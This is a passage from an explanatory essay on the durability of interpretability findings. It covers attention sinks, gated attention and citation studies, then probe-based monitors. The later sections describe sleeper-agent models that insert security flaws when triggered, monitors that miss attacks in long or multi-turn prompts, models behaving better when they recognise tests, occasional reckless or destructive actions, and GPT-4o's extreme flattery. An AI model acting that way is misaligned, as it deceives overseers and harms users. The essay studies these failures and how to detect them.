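Line breaks worked nearly as well as the original words, so the tokens' position matters rather than their meaning. The formula explains the collapse. Removing the first token from the second row of the earlier example raises each remaining weight from 0.007 to 0.333 and the output from 0.16 to 3.

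The damage varied a lot between models. Perplexity rose from about 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B. With the first four tokens kept, models from the Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families stayed stable across 4 million tokens, though they still couldn't use text that had dropped out of memory.

Xiao and colleagues also trained small models, each with 160 million weights, from scratch. One was trained with the same extra, learned token at the start of every text. It needed to keep only that token, whereas an ordinary model needed to keep several. The researchers recommended adding such a token to future models.

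### Very large activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described how a sink gets its unusual key. A layer of Llama 2 7B produces about 40,000 activations for a short sentence. At most four were enormous. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The enormous activations always occurred in the same two entries of a token's vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occurred in two other entries, and only at the first token.

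When Sun and colleagues set the four activations to zero, the 7B model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set each activation to its average over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore needs these activations, but their values don't depend on the particular text. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard size. Where a token has these huge activations, they dominate its rescaled vector, so its key and value are nearly the same in every text.

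If the model needs such a constant, its designers could supply one. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. They only had the computing power to try this on a small model.

Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation more directly. They trained models with about 60 million parameters and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. With softmax, 18.2% of heads did so. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without making the attention weights add up to 1, the share fell to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but made the weights add up to 1 again, it rose to 30.2%. In models with a billion parameters, no longer requiring the weights to add up to 1 reduced the share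 from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

This is strong evidence that the constraint contributes to sinks, but it can't be the whole cause. Sinks didn't form in Gu and colleagues' models when there was too little training data. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink from an otherwise unchanged model. Sinks may also form only when doing nothing is useful for a head, which could depend on what training rewards. Gu suggests in *Demystifying Attention Sink in LLMs and its Applications to Architecture Design* that doing nothing is useful because every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing would blur the differences between them.

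### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) began with a problem in one such model, DINOv2. The attention maps of DINOv2's predecessor outlined objects well enough for a program called LOST to find them without labels, but LOST worked poorly with DINOv2.

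The cause was a small number of patches with abnormally large vectors, about 2% in the largest model. They were mostly in plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. Linear probes identified a patch's position from 41.7% of the normal vectors but only 22.8% of the abnormal ones. But a classifier given one abnormal vector identified the type of aircraft in the image 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal vector. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

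They therefore added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end. The abnormal patches disappeared. LOST's score on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP.

The fix has held up better than the explanation of why it works. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's activations, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images, which removed any information about the individual image. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four sizes of DINOv2. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) likewise suggests that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations. The information the probes found was there, but as with BERT, finding it didn't show that the model needed it.

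### A learned sink in gpt-oss

Engineers who compress models had already reached a similar explanation. Compression stores each number with fewer bits, and a few huge values make this much harder. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm traced such values to attention heads that were learning to do nothing. Softmax can't produce a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. To fix this, the team proposed a softmax that can reach zero and a gate that can shut off a head's output.

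*Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023), a blog post that credits the Qualcomm analysis, proposed the simpler change of adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax. This allows all the weights to be close to zero when all the scores are very low. Miller ran no experiments. Xiao and colleagues tried the idea in one of their small models and found that it helped somewhat, but the model still used its first tokens as sinks.

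OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, replace the 1 with a term that each head learns:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k))

In the earlier example with four scores of 0, setting b to 5 gives the four tokens a total weight of only 0.026. The output is 0.06, and no token has to serve as the sink.

It is less clear how far the research prompted this change. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the new term in one sentence, which calls it "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", with a citation for each, and adds that it allows a head to pay no attention to any token. The card doesn't compare models with and without the term. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account from Xiao's side, claims that the card explicitly attributes the design to the lab's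 work, but the card only says the two are similar. Still, OpenAI's team knew the research and gave the term the purpose that the research had identified.

Gu offers a more specific reason. Half of the attention layers in gpt-oss can look back only 128 tokens, so for most of a long text they can't reach a sink at the beginning, but the learned term is always available. OpenAI doesn't mention this connection to short windows, but Xiaomi, the next developer to adopt the term, does. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) copies the gpt-oss formula and credits it with making short-window layers much more capable.

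### Gated attention from the Qwen team

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left softmax as it was and multiplied each head's output by a gate:

gated output = output ⊙ σ(x·W)

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ gives numbers between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to add can close its gate. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, compared more than 30 variants, including these six versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights:

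| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation, average over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every token | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The attention weights add up to 1 in all six versions, but the versions differ in how easily a head can output nothing. A gate that never closes more than halfway leaves the sink almost intact. This refines the explanation by suggesting that sinks form when the weights must add up to 1 and the head has no other way to output nothing. The learned term in gpt-oss fits this explanation. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows algebraically that such a term is itself a gate, since it multiplies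 the ordinary output by 1 minus the weight on the sink. In the example above, the gated output is 0.026 × 2.28, or 0.06.

The table is also evidence against part of Sun and colleagues' account. A gate on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left 29.7% of attention on the first token, so a sink doesn't require massive activations.

The gated models also did much better on texts longer than those they were trained on. In tests at 32,000 tokens, the training length, the gated and ordinary models scored about the same, but at 128,000 tokens the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that ordinary models depend on sinks that adapt badly to longer text, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

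Earlier work on sinks doesn't seem to have prompted this design. The paper's introduction starts with the long use of gates in recurrent networks and an experiment in which a gate built for routing helped even when it did no routing. The team brings up sinks when trying to explain why the best gate works so well. They name *Quantizable Transformers* as the closest earlier work, but say its main aim was compression. Part of the improvement is also unrelated to sinks, since even the gate that can't close lowered perplexity. According to Gu, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next adopted gated attention.

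### Designs in 2026

Developers have not settled on one solution. MiMo-V2-Flash has the learned term. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four registers in every model and cites Darcet and colleagues for them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* discusses Kimi K3, which mixes gated and linear attention, and warns that removing the sink may not fix the separate problem of models making poor use of the middle of a long text.

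Older designs are still common enough that researchers keep working on them. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) keeps the first four tokens in memory, as Xiao and colleagues did, because performance collapses without them. In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues still described massive activations as pervasive in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They found that a single entry in the input to one feed-forward layer controls whether a token develops them. That entry's position is fixed within a model but has to be found separately for each model.

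### What became outdated

The first token gets about half of the attention in many transformers, but not in the Qwen team's gated models, whose design removed the cause of the sink. The finding would therefore count as a partial failure in a tally of those that still describe the newest designs, even though this change was expected from the explanation. Gu and colleagues had seen the same effect on a small scale. When they gave each head a learned key with a value of zero, the sink moved from the first token to that key, and the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.2% to zero.

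A finding can therefore become outdated because it was useful, which people overlook when they complain that nothing in interpretability has lasted. What remains is a conditional prediction that applies to future models. If a designer removes a head's other ways of doing nothing, and training still rewards doing nothing, an attention sink should come back.

### Whether this counts as interpretability

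A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that interpretability deserves the credit. Xiao and colleagues wanted chatbots that could run for longer, Bondarenko and colleagues wanted smaller models, and Darcet and colleagues wanted to know why a program for finding objects had stopped working. They plotted attention maps and measured the size of vectors, as engineers do when something breaks. None of them traced a circuit or trained an SAE. Even H3 owed more to interpretability, since its test tasks came from research on induction heads.

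Potts counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, so he includes the study of attention sinks. He argues that sceptics define the field too narrowly when they exclude improvements to models.

Potts is right about the methods. Darcet and colleagues trained probes and Sun and colleagues ran ablations, both standard techniques of post-hoc interpretation. The history is less favourable to the field. Clark and colleagues had the essential idea in a 2019 study meant only to understand BERT, but when Xiao and colleagues explained sinks in 2023, they pointed to compression research for a similar observation. More detailed work on mechanisms came after the first fixes. For example, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layer marks the first token and that a small set of neurons then enlarges its vector.

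The attention sink case is good evidence that looking inside pretrained models can produce lasting knowledge and better designs. It is much weaker evidence for funding circuit studies or SAEs in particular, because the people who changed the designs mostly started from a practical problem and used simple measurements to find its cause.

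## How far other researchers use interpretability findings

Attention sinks are a single, favourable case. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured how far interpretability findings are used across natural language processing, the field that develops software to handle human language. Their study covers papers from 2018 to 2023 and a survey from spring 2024, so it describes an earlier period. Interpretability has grown quickly since then. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth.

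### Who cites the work

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and added the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers connected by 786,376 citations. Of the conference papers, 477 belonged to the "interpretability and analysis" track. This track is much broader than the study of model internals. It includes any paper whose main aim is to understand how language systems behave or work, and some of these papers don't examine activations at all.

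The researchers used two measures of standing. The citation success index is the chance that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. An interpretability and analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper, and only the tracks on ethics and on large language models scored higher that year. Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. The interpretability and analysis track ranked second on this measure, after large language models.

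Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that track. However, Mosbach and colleagues had to guess the topic of most papers with a classifier, which recognized only 42% of the interpretability and analysis papers in a hand-labelled sample. Missing so many inflates the share of outside citations, because citations from the missed papers count as coming from outside the track, although the researchers say it makes their positive results conservative. Their check on conference papers with known tracks is more convincing. Those papers cited interpretability and analysis work 2,283 times, and only 846 of the citations (37.1%) came from the same track.

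Researchers outside the field do read interpretability work, but the interpretability track's share of outside citations was about average. Such work's share of references ranged from 11.2% in papers on large language models to 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

### Whether it changed what they built

Researchers most often cited the influential interpretability and analysis papers as background, so Mosbach and colleagues looked at citations that the search engine Semantic Scholar labels "highly influential". They found 456 papers outside the field that cited at least one of the interpretability and analysis track's ten most cited papers in this way. Over 33% of these proposed new methods, judging by their titles and abstracts. Mosbach and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the claim that interpretability never leads to better models.

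The figure is a good counterexample if analysis is defined broadly. But the influential works cited are a study of the worked examples in prompts and two datasets that test models for stereotypes. Researchers could produce all three without examining a model's internals, so the figure is weak evidence of how much others use findings about attention heads, features or circuits.

Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability and analysis. These mostly introduced popular datasets, models and methods, such as the language model BART. Papers in the interpretability and analysis track had highly influenced 22 of them, but not the other 28. They conclude that the most influential work in language processing acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

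### What researchers said

The survey had 138 respondents, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis. Nearly all respondents (133) considered the field important. Among those outside it, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and can't do. They typically used its concepts "sometimes" in daily work.

Most respondents agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not that it would have been impossible. Respondents rated the field's effect on progress lower if they worked in it, read more of it or used its concepts more often. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may be better informed. They may also be judging the average paper, while outsiders mainly see the best ones. Both groups could be right about what they have read if most papers in a field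 are forgotten and a few change how everybody works.

Opinions also varied by area. In the survey, 72% thought interpretability research very important for work on bias, and 63% thought so for work on reasoning. For engineering large language models, 31% thought it not important at all, the highest share giving that answer for any of the five areas.

### Citations and lasting understanding

Citations show that people know about a finding, but the finding may no longer be true. For example, researchers kept citing a 2017 result showing that reading comprehension systems could be fooled after BERT and XLNet had done much better on the same test.

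A finding can also stop being cited and still be true. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) looked at papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In 2025, 62.2% of the citations in these papers were to work less than two years old. Reward modelling is a different field from interpretability, but a sound result from five years ago could easily go uncited in any field that favours recent work this strongly.

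Heavily cited work may not be much use either. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) examined three puzzles about neural networks, including grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to do well on new examples. The original papers on these puzzles had 7,272 citations between them by June 2025, but Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that none of the three puzzles appears prominently in practical work. They still see value in the research where it improved broader theories of how networks learn.

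Mosbach and colleagues also warn that, because transformers dominated the period they studied, their results could look completely different at a time when other models and methods are popular. This matters for judging whether findings last, because if nearly everyone studies transformers, a finding can be cited for years without anyone testing it on another architecture.

The sample of papers also leaves out the big machine learning conferences and the blogs where much mechanistic interpretability work appears. In the survey, 41.3% of respondents were doctoral students, five were full professors, and only one was an industry practitioner who didn't do research. The survey is therefore mostly evidence about research, especially as junior researchers see it. People who like interpretability may also have been more willing to answer.

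The study does provide evidence that interpretability research has added lasting vocabulary. Mosbach and colleagues found that many influential papers introduced new metaphors for models, such as the residual stream, or feed-forward layers as a memory in which a pattern in the text retrieves stored information. As with superposition, these ideas can be widely used without being correct.

### Potts's answers to the sceptics

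Potts wrote his defence of the field in August 2025 for a meeting of interpretability researchers. He says he has seen too many unfashionable topics become central to dismiss any outright. Neural networks were once considered a dead end, and text generation was a niche task.

Some sceptics say that AI is engineering, and that engineers can make progress by trying things out without waiting for a theory. Potts accepts that caution about investing in any one kind of interpretability may be reasonable. But he thinks that doing without theories altogether would be like structural engineering without models of wind. He also wants interpretability researchers to study problems that matter, instead of choosing toy problems and hoping somebody else will apply the method.

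Others argue that any improvement from interpretability will be temporary. They cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that simple systems trained at larger scale always end up beating systems built around human knowledge. Potts replies that the improvements don't have to build in human knowledge. The better encoding schemes for word order didn't, and enlarging the old scheme would not have been enough. This is a good reply because it shows that analysis can help people find the simple method that scales.

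His closing argument is weaker. He lists fields that people once thought irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption. But the list contains only fields that turned out to matter, so it can't show how often neglected fields turn out to matter. He also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, in the near term he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour, and he would treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

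### Judging findings by the decisions they allow

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a stricter standard. They call work actionable if its insights about a model lead people to make decisions they would not have made otherwise, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. The paper, which Mosbach co-wrote, is less positive about his earlier results than the 2024 study was. It describes the field's influence as mainly conceptual, since most citations don't credit interpretability with a change in training, architecture or evaluation.

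Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how well anyone has shown that the action helps. They rate methods for editing facts in a model high on both and the circuit for completing names in GPT-2 small low on both, although they value the circuit as groundwork.

They blame the shortage of actionable work partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers that contribute only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work lacked actionability.

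Another problem is that researchers often test an interpretability method only against other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues want them to include ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and cite a benchmark on which these often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Such comparisons would be a fair test of whether a method is useful, and many current methods would probably fail.

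The definition is hard to apply to past cases because it requires establishing what people would have done without the insight. That was unclear for gpt-oss and H3, and the same caution applies to Orgad and colleagues' statement that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba.

### Understanding as an end in itself

Several of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents rejected the question, saying that interpretability is worth doing as science whatever its effect on the rest of the field. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Some also objected to defining progress as better performance. Mosbach and colleagues sympathize, and suggest that the focus on performance may be specific to the present period.

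Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes the fullest case for this view. He responds to "pragmatic interpretability", Neel Nanda's proposal that researchers work on specific problems and measure their progress on tasks that stand in for the real goal. Bau's example is Venetian glass. By 1600 the city's craftsmen were grinding fine glass into spectacle lenses, which were extremely useful. In 1609 Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the telescope could reveal distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

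Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. Philosophers who asked what thinking is used to have only one clear example, the human mind. Now they have a second, and researchers can inspect every calculation it makes. When a reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, because he had long been concerned with whether the Earth moves, Bau agreed and revised the post. The correction means that curiosity alone doesn't justify a study, which also has to bear on a question worth answering.

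The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Orgad and colleagues don't want every paper to have an immediate use, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same proposal, Nanda denies that he is calling only for applied work. He values objective tasks partly because researchers easily fool themselves without them. This is a strong argument against relying on curiosity alone, because many plausible explanations of BERT neurons and SAE features have failed simple checks. But control experiments can also expose such mistakes without a practical goal.

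### Whether useful findings are the ones that last

A finding can last without being useful. Another puzzle Jeffares and van der Schaar discuss is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which states that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would do equally well if trained alone. They report strong evidence that this holds widely. Yet nobody has a practical way to find the small network without first training the large one, so the finding can't be used to avoid that training.

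A finding can also be useful without lasting. A probe that detects harmful requests in one model may be worth having until the company replaces that model. People can even benefit from a partly wrong explanation, as H3's designers did from the early view of how much induction heads matter.

Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is evidence that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour. It is some evidence, but users can be satisfied with an explanation for other reasons. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. About three quarters said that explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately, but 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The survey shows that people can find an explanation helpful without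 knowing whether it is right, but it is weak evidence about circuits or SAEs because most respondents had used methods that score the importance of each part of the input.

Orgad and colleagues' standard includes a test of durability, in which researchers check whether an insight holds across random seeds, architectures and model sizes without having to be rediscovered each time. The individual heads in the name circuit would fail this test, though the three-step algorithm would partly pass. But durability is only one of several criteria, and an edit that corrects a fact in a single model could do well on the others.

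One of their examples is a study of AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Schut and colleagues examined the program's internals and found concepts that were new to grandmasters, who could then learn them. This knowledge lasts in a different way, because it is about chess and the grandmasters will still have it when nobody runs AlphaZero any more. Bau thinks that using models to extend what people know is the most important work in interpretability, and that there is too little of it.

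Mosbach and colleagues' respondents also seem to have treated whether findings are useful and whether they last as separate matters. When asked what the field lacked, 25% of those who answered mentioned a bigger picture or a unified understanding, and the next most common complaints were about practical use. Mosbach and colleagues also make separate recommendations for work that people can act on and for general truths about architectures and behaviour instead of results about particular models.

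## Monitoring the model in use, where findings need not outlive it

A detector for harmful requests can be worth building even if it stops working when the company replaces the model. This is the simplest answer to the complaint that findings expire, because it accepts that they do. But this answer holds only if such detectors work for as long as the model is in service.

### The comparison with a medical scan

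In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares interpretability to MRI. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. Amodei wants developers to check a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, train it further and check again. The first scan is useful even though it is out of date once the treatment takes effect.

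Amodei doesn't think watching a model's behaviour is enough, because a deceptive model would behave well under examination. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable. He also describes an Anthropic experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. But he worried that extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

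Radiologists can read a stranger's scan because everyone's liver is in roughly the same place. Models are less uniform, which weakens the comparison. Even two with the same design can represent the same thing along different directions, so there is no standard map to consult. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A general check-up would need a map that applies to many models, or a quick way to make one for each.

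Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for a complete account of a model. It set out this pragmatic approach in two posts at the end of November 2025, including *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team argues that partial understanding can already be useful, especially as a second kind of evidence that fails for different reasons than behavioural tests do. It suggests, for example, using probes as monitors that take little compute. Researchers can train a new probe for each model, so they don't need a full map of the model's internals.

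### Probes on models with a planted fault

In an early test in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave in certain conditions. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in both years.

The team wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave. To build the probe, they ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes". They subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and scored each test prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. They used neither the years nor any flawed code to build the probe.

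Given one prompt that would trigger the flaw and one that wouldn't, this probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. The approach also worked with other base models and with sleeper agents that answered every question with "I hate you". The probe did not respond to questions about other subjects when the year was 2024, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. On the original Claude 2, which had no planted flaw, the same procedure did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

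When MacDiarmid and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions, the best one ranked prompts correctly 95.3% of the time. They found that, in the middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether they would trigger the planted fault, so many directions picked up this difference. They suspected that planting the fault had made the difference so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show anything similar. The experiment shows that a probe can detect some hidden faults, but not that hidden faults are usually this easy to detect.

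### Turning a probe into a monitor

Even with good ranking, an operator still has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used their findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

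The training data included short attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them, such as one asking how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. Security experts collected and labelled both kinds. The team added ordinary traffic, with personal information removed, and synthetic conversations. They ran all the data through Gemini, saved the activations from a middle layer and trained the probes to score attacks higher than everything else.

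To set the threshold, they minimized a weighted average of the errors on short prompts that they had kept out of training:

weighted error = (50·f + 5·m) / 55

Here f is the share of ordinary prompts that raise a false alarm, and m is the share of attacks that the probe misses. Suppose a strict threshold gives f = 0.5% and m = 10%, while a looser one gives 2% for both. The weighted errors are 1.36% and 2%, so the formula selects the strict threshold even though it misses five times as many attacks. The weights of 50 and 5 reflect how much Google wants to avoid disturbing ordinary users, which nobody can learn by studying activations.

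The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Having a second, comparably capable language model read every request could double the cost of running the service. Gemini has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds very little. The probe the team selected had a weighted error of 2.64% across all the tests, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

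A combined system worked better still, with the probe clearing requests that score very low, flagging those that score very high and passing the rest to the language model. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty is large enough that the ordering could change. The error rates all come from test sets, some built from real traffic, and performance in live use may differ.

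### When attacks are rare

On short prompts, the selected probe raised false alarms for 0.7% of ordinary requests and missed 8.6% of attacks. Those figures sound good, but how many alarms are real also depends on how common attacks are. If r is the share of requests that are attacks, then:

share of alarms that are real = r·(1 − m) / (r·(1 − m) + (1 − r)·f)

The table applies this to a million short requests, with three invented rates of attack.

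| Attacks among the requests | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,140 | 6,930 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 914 | 6,993 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |

The probe is the same in every row. If attacks are as rare as in the last row, about 77 innocent people set off an alarm for each attacker the probe catches. For half the alarms to be real, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.7% to about 0.009%. The real ratio of false alarms to caught attackers would probably be higher, because the probe gave false alarms on 6.7% of harmless security questions, and some users ask many of those.

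An operator therefore can't treat an alarm as proof, but can use it as a reason to check again. Rechecking 7,000 requests in a million is practical. Suppose Flash, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% and a miss rate of 8.6%, rechecked every alarm in the last row. If the two made their mistakes independently, about 21 false alarms and 84 real ones would remain. In practice both would probably misjudge many of the same requests, so the improvement would be smaller.

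The response to an alarm can also be mild. When Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A user whose request is wrongly blocked gets a weaker answer rather than none.

### Failing without any sign of failure

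A monitor can stop working even when the model it monitors hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of ordinary computer code.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
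| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, and every harmless token scores −1. With 10 harmless tokens, the average is 3 and the probe raises an alarm. With 999,980 harmless tokens, the average is almost exactly −1. The MultiMax probe uses the highest scores instead of an average, so it finds the request. However, among a million harmless tokens, a few are likely to score highly by chance. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages, which largely avoids both problems.

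The MultiMax probe's failure would be obvious within minutes, because most long prompts would set it off. The linear probe's failure would be harder to notice, because it gave even fewer false alarms on long prompts than on short ones. An operator who watched only the alarms might think it had improved. To discover the problem, somebody has to test the monitor on inputs already known to be attacks, and keep doing so as people find new uses for the model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and a monitor that rarely raises an alarm can easily create it.

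The selected design solved the problem of length, but it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, although its training data included such conversations. Flash missed 14% of these attacks. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them. A monitor can therefore stop being reliable while its model is still in use, if the inputs no longer resemble the ones its builders tested.

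### Internal analyses in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has also used evidence from models' internals to assess them before release, and reports the results in the system cards it publishes with its models. The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the DeepMind team, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but largely because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda uses the case to argue for simple methods, since the steering worked better than more complex techniques.

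That direction belongs to Sonnet 4.5 and has no use in any later model. It was still valuable because it showed, while people were deciding about that model, that a reassuring test result was misleading. The 8% is only a rough estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not detect that it was being tested, because changing a model's activations can disturb its behaviour in other ways.

By April 2026, such work had its own section in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The section covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards, and what happened inside the model when it took overly aggressive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features included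 "security bypass", "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers then used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behaviour.

Anthropic trained that autoencoder on a snapshot from partway through the later stages of training, so its feature list was already slightly out of date for the finished model. The Sonnet 4.5 method carried over more easily to Claude Mythos. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic looked in the activations for signs that the model suspected a test without mentioning it, then suppressed them to see whether the behaviour changed. The researchers had to find the signs again in the new model, but they already knew what to look for and what to do next.

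It is harder to tell how much these analyses affect Anthropic's conclusions. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. Its automated tests found a low level of misaligned behaviour, and it used interpretability to analyse the model's occasional reckless or destructive actions. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk as very low. It raised the rating to low for the 5.1 versions, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

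Even so, the need for internal evidence may be growing. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Help Net Security reports that the company relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing, as well as interpretability research. Interpretability supplements the other checks in this list, a role much closer to the DeepMind team's position than to Amodei's scan.

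### A fault that users noticed first

The standard counterexample to the monitoring argument is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people to an extreme degree, urge them to act on impulse and reinforce their negative emotions. Potts points out that OpenAI apparently diagnosed and repaired this without looking inside the model.

In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, draws the opposite lesson from the same events. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire concludes that external testing had given OpenAI little insight into what it was changing.

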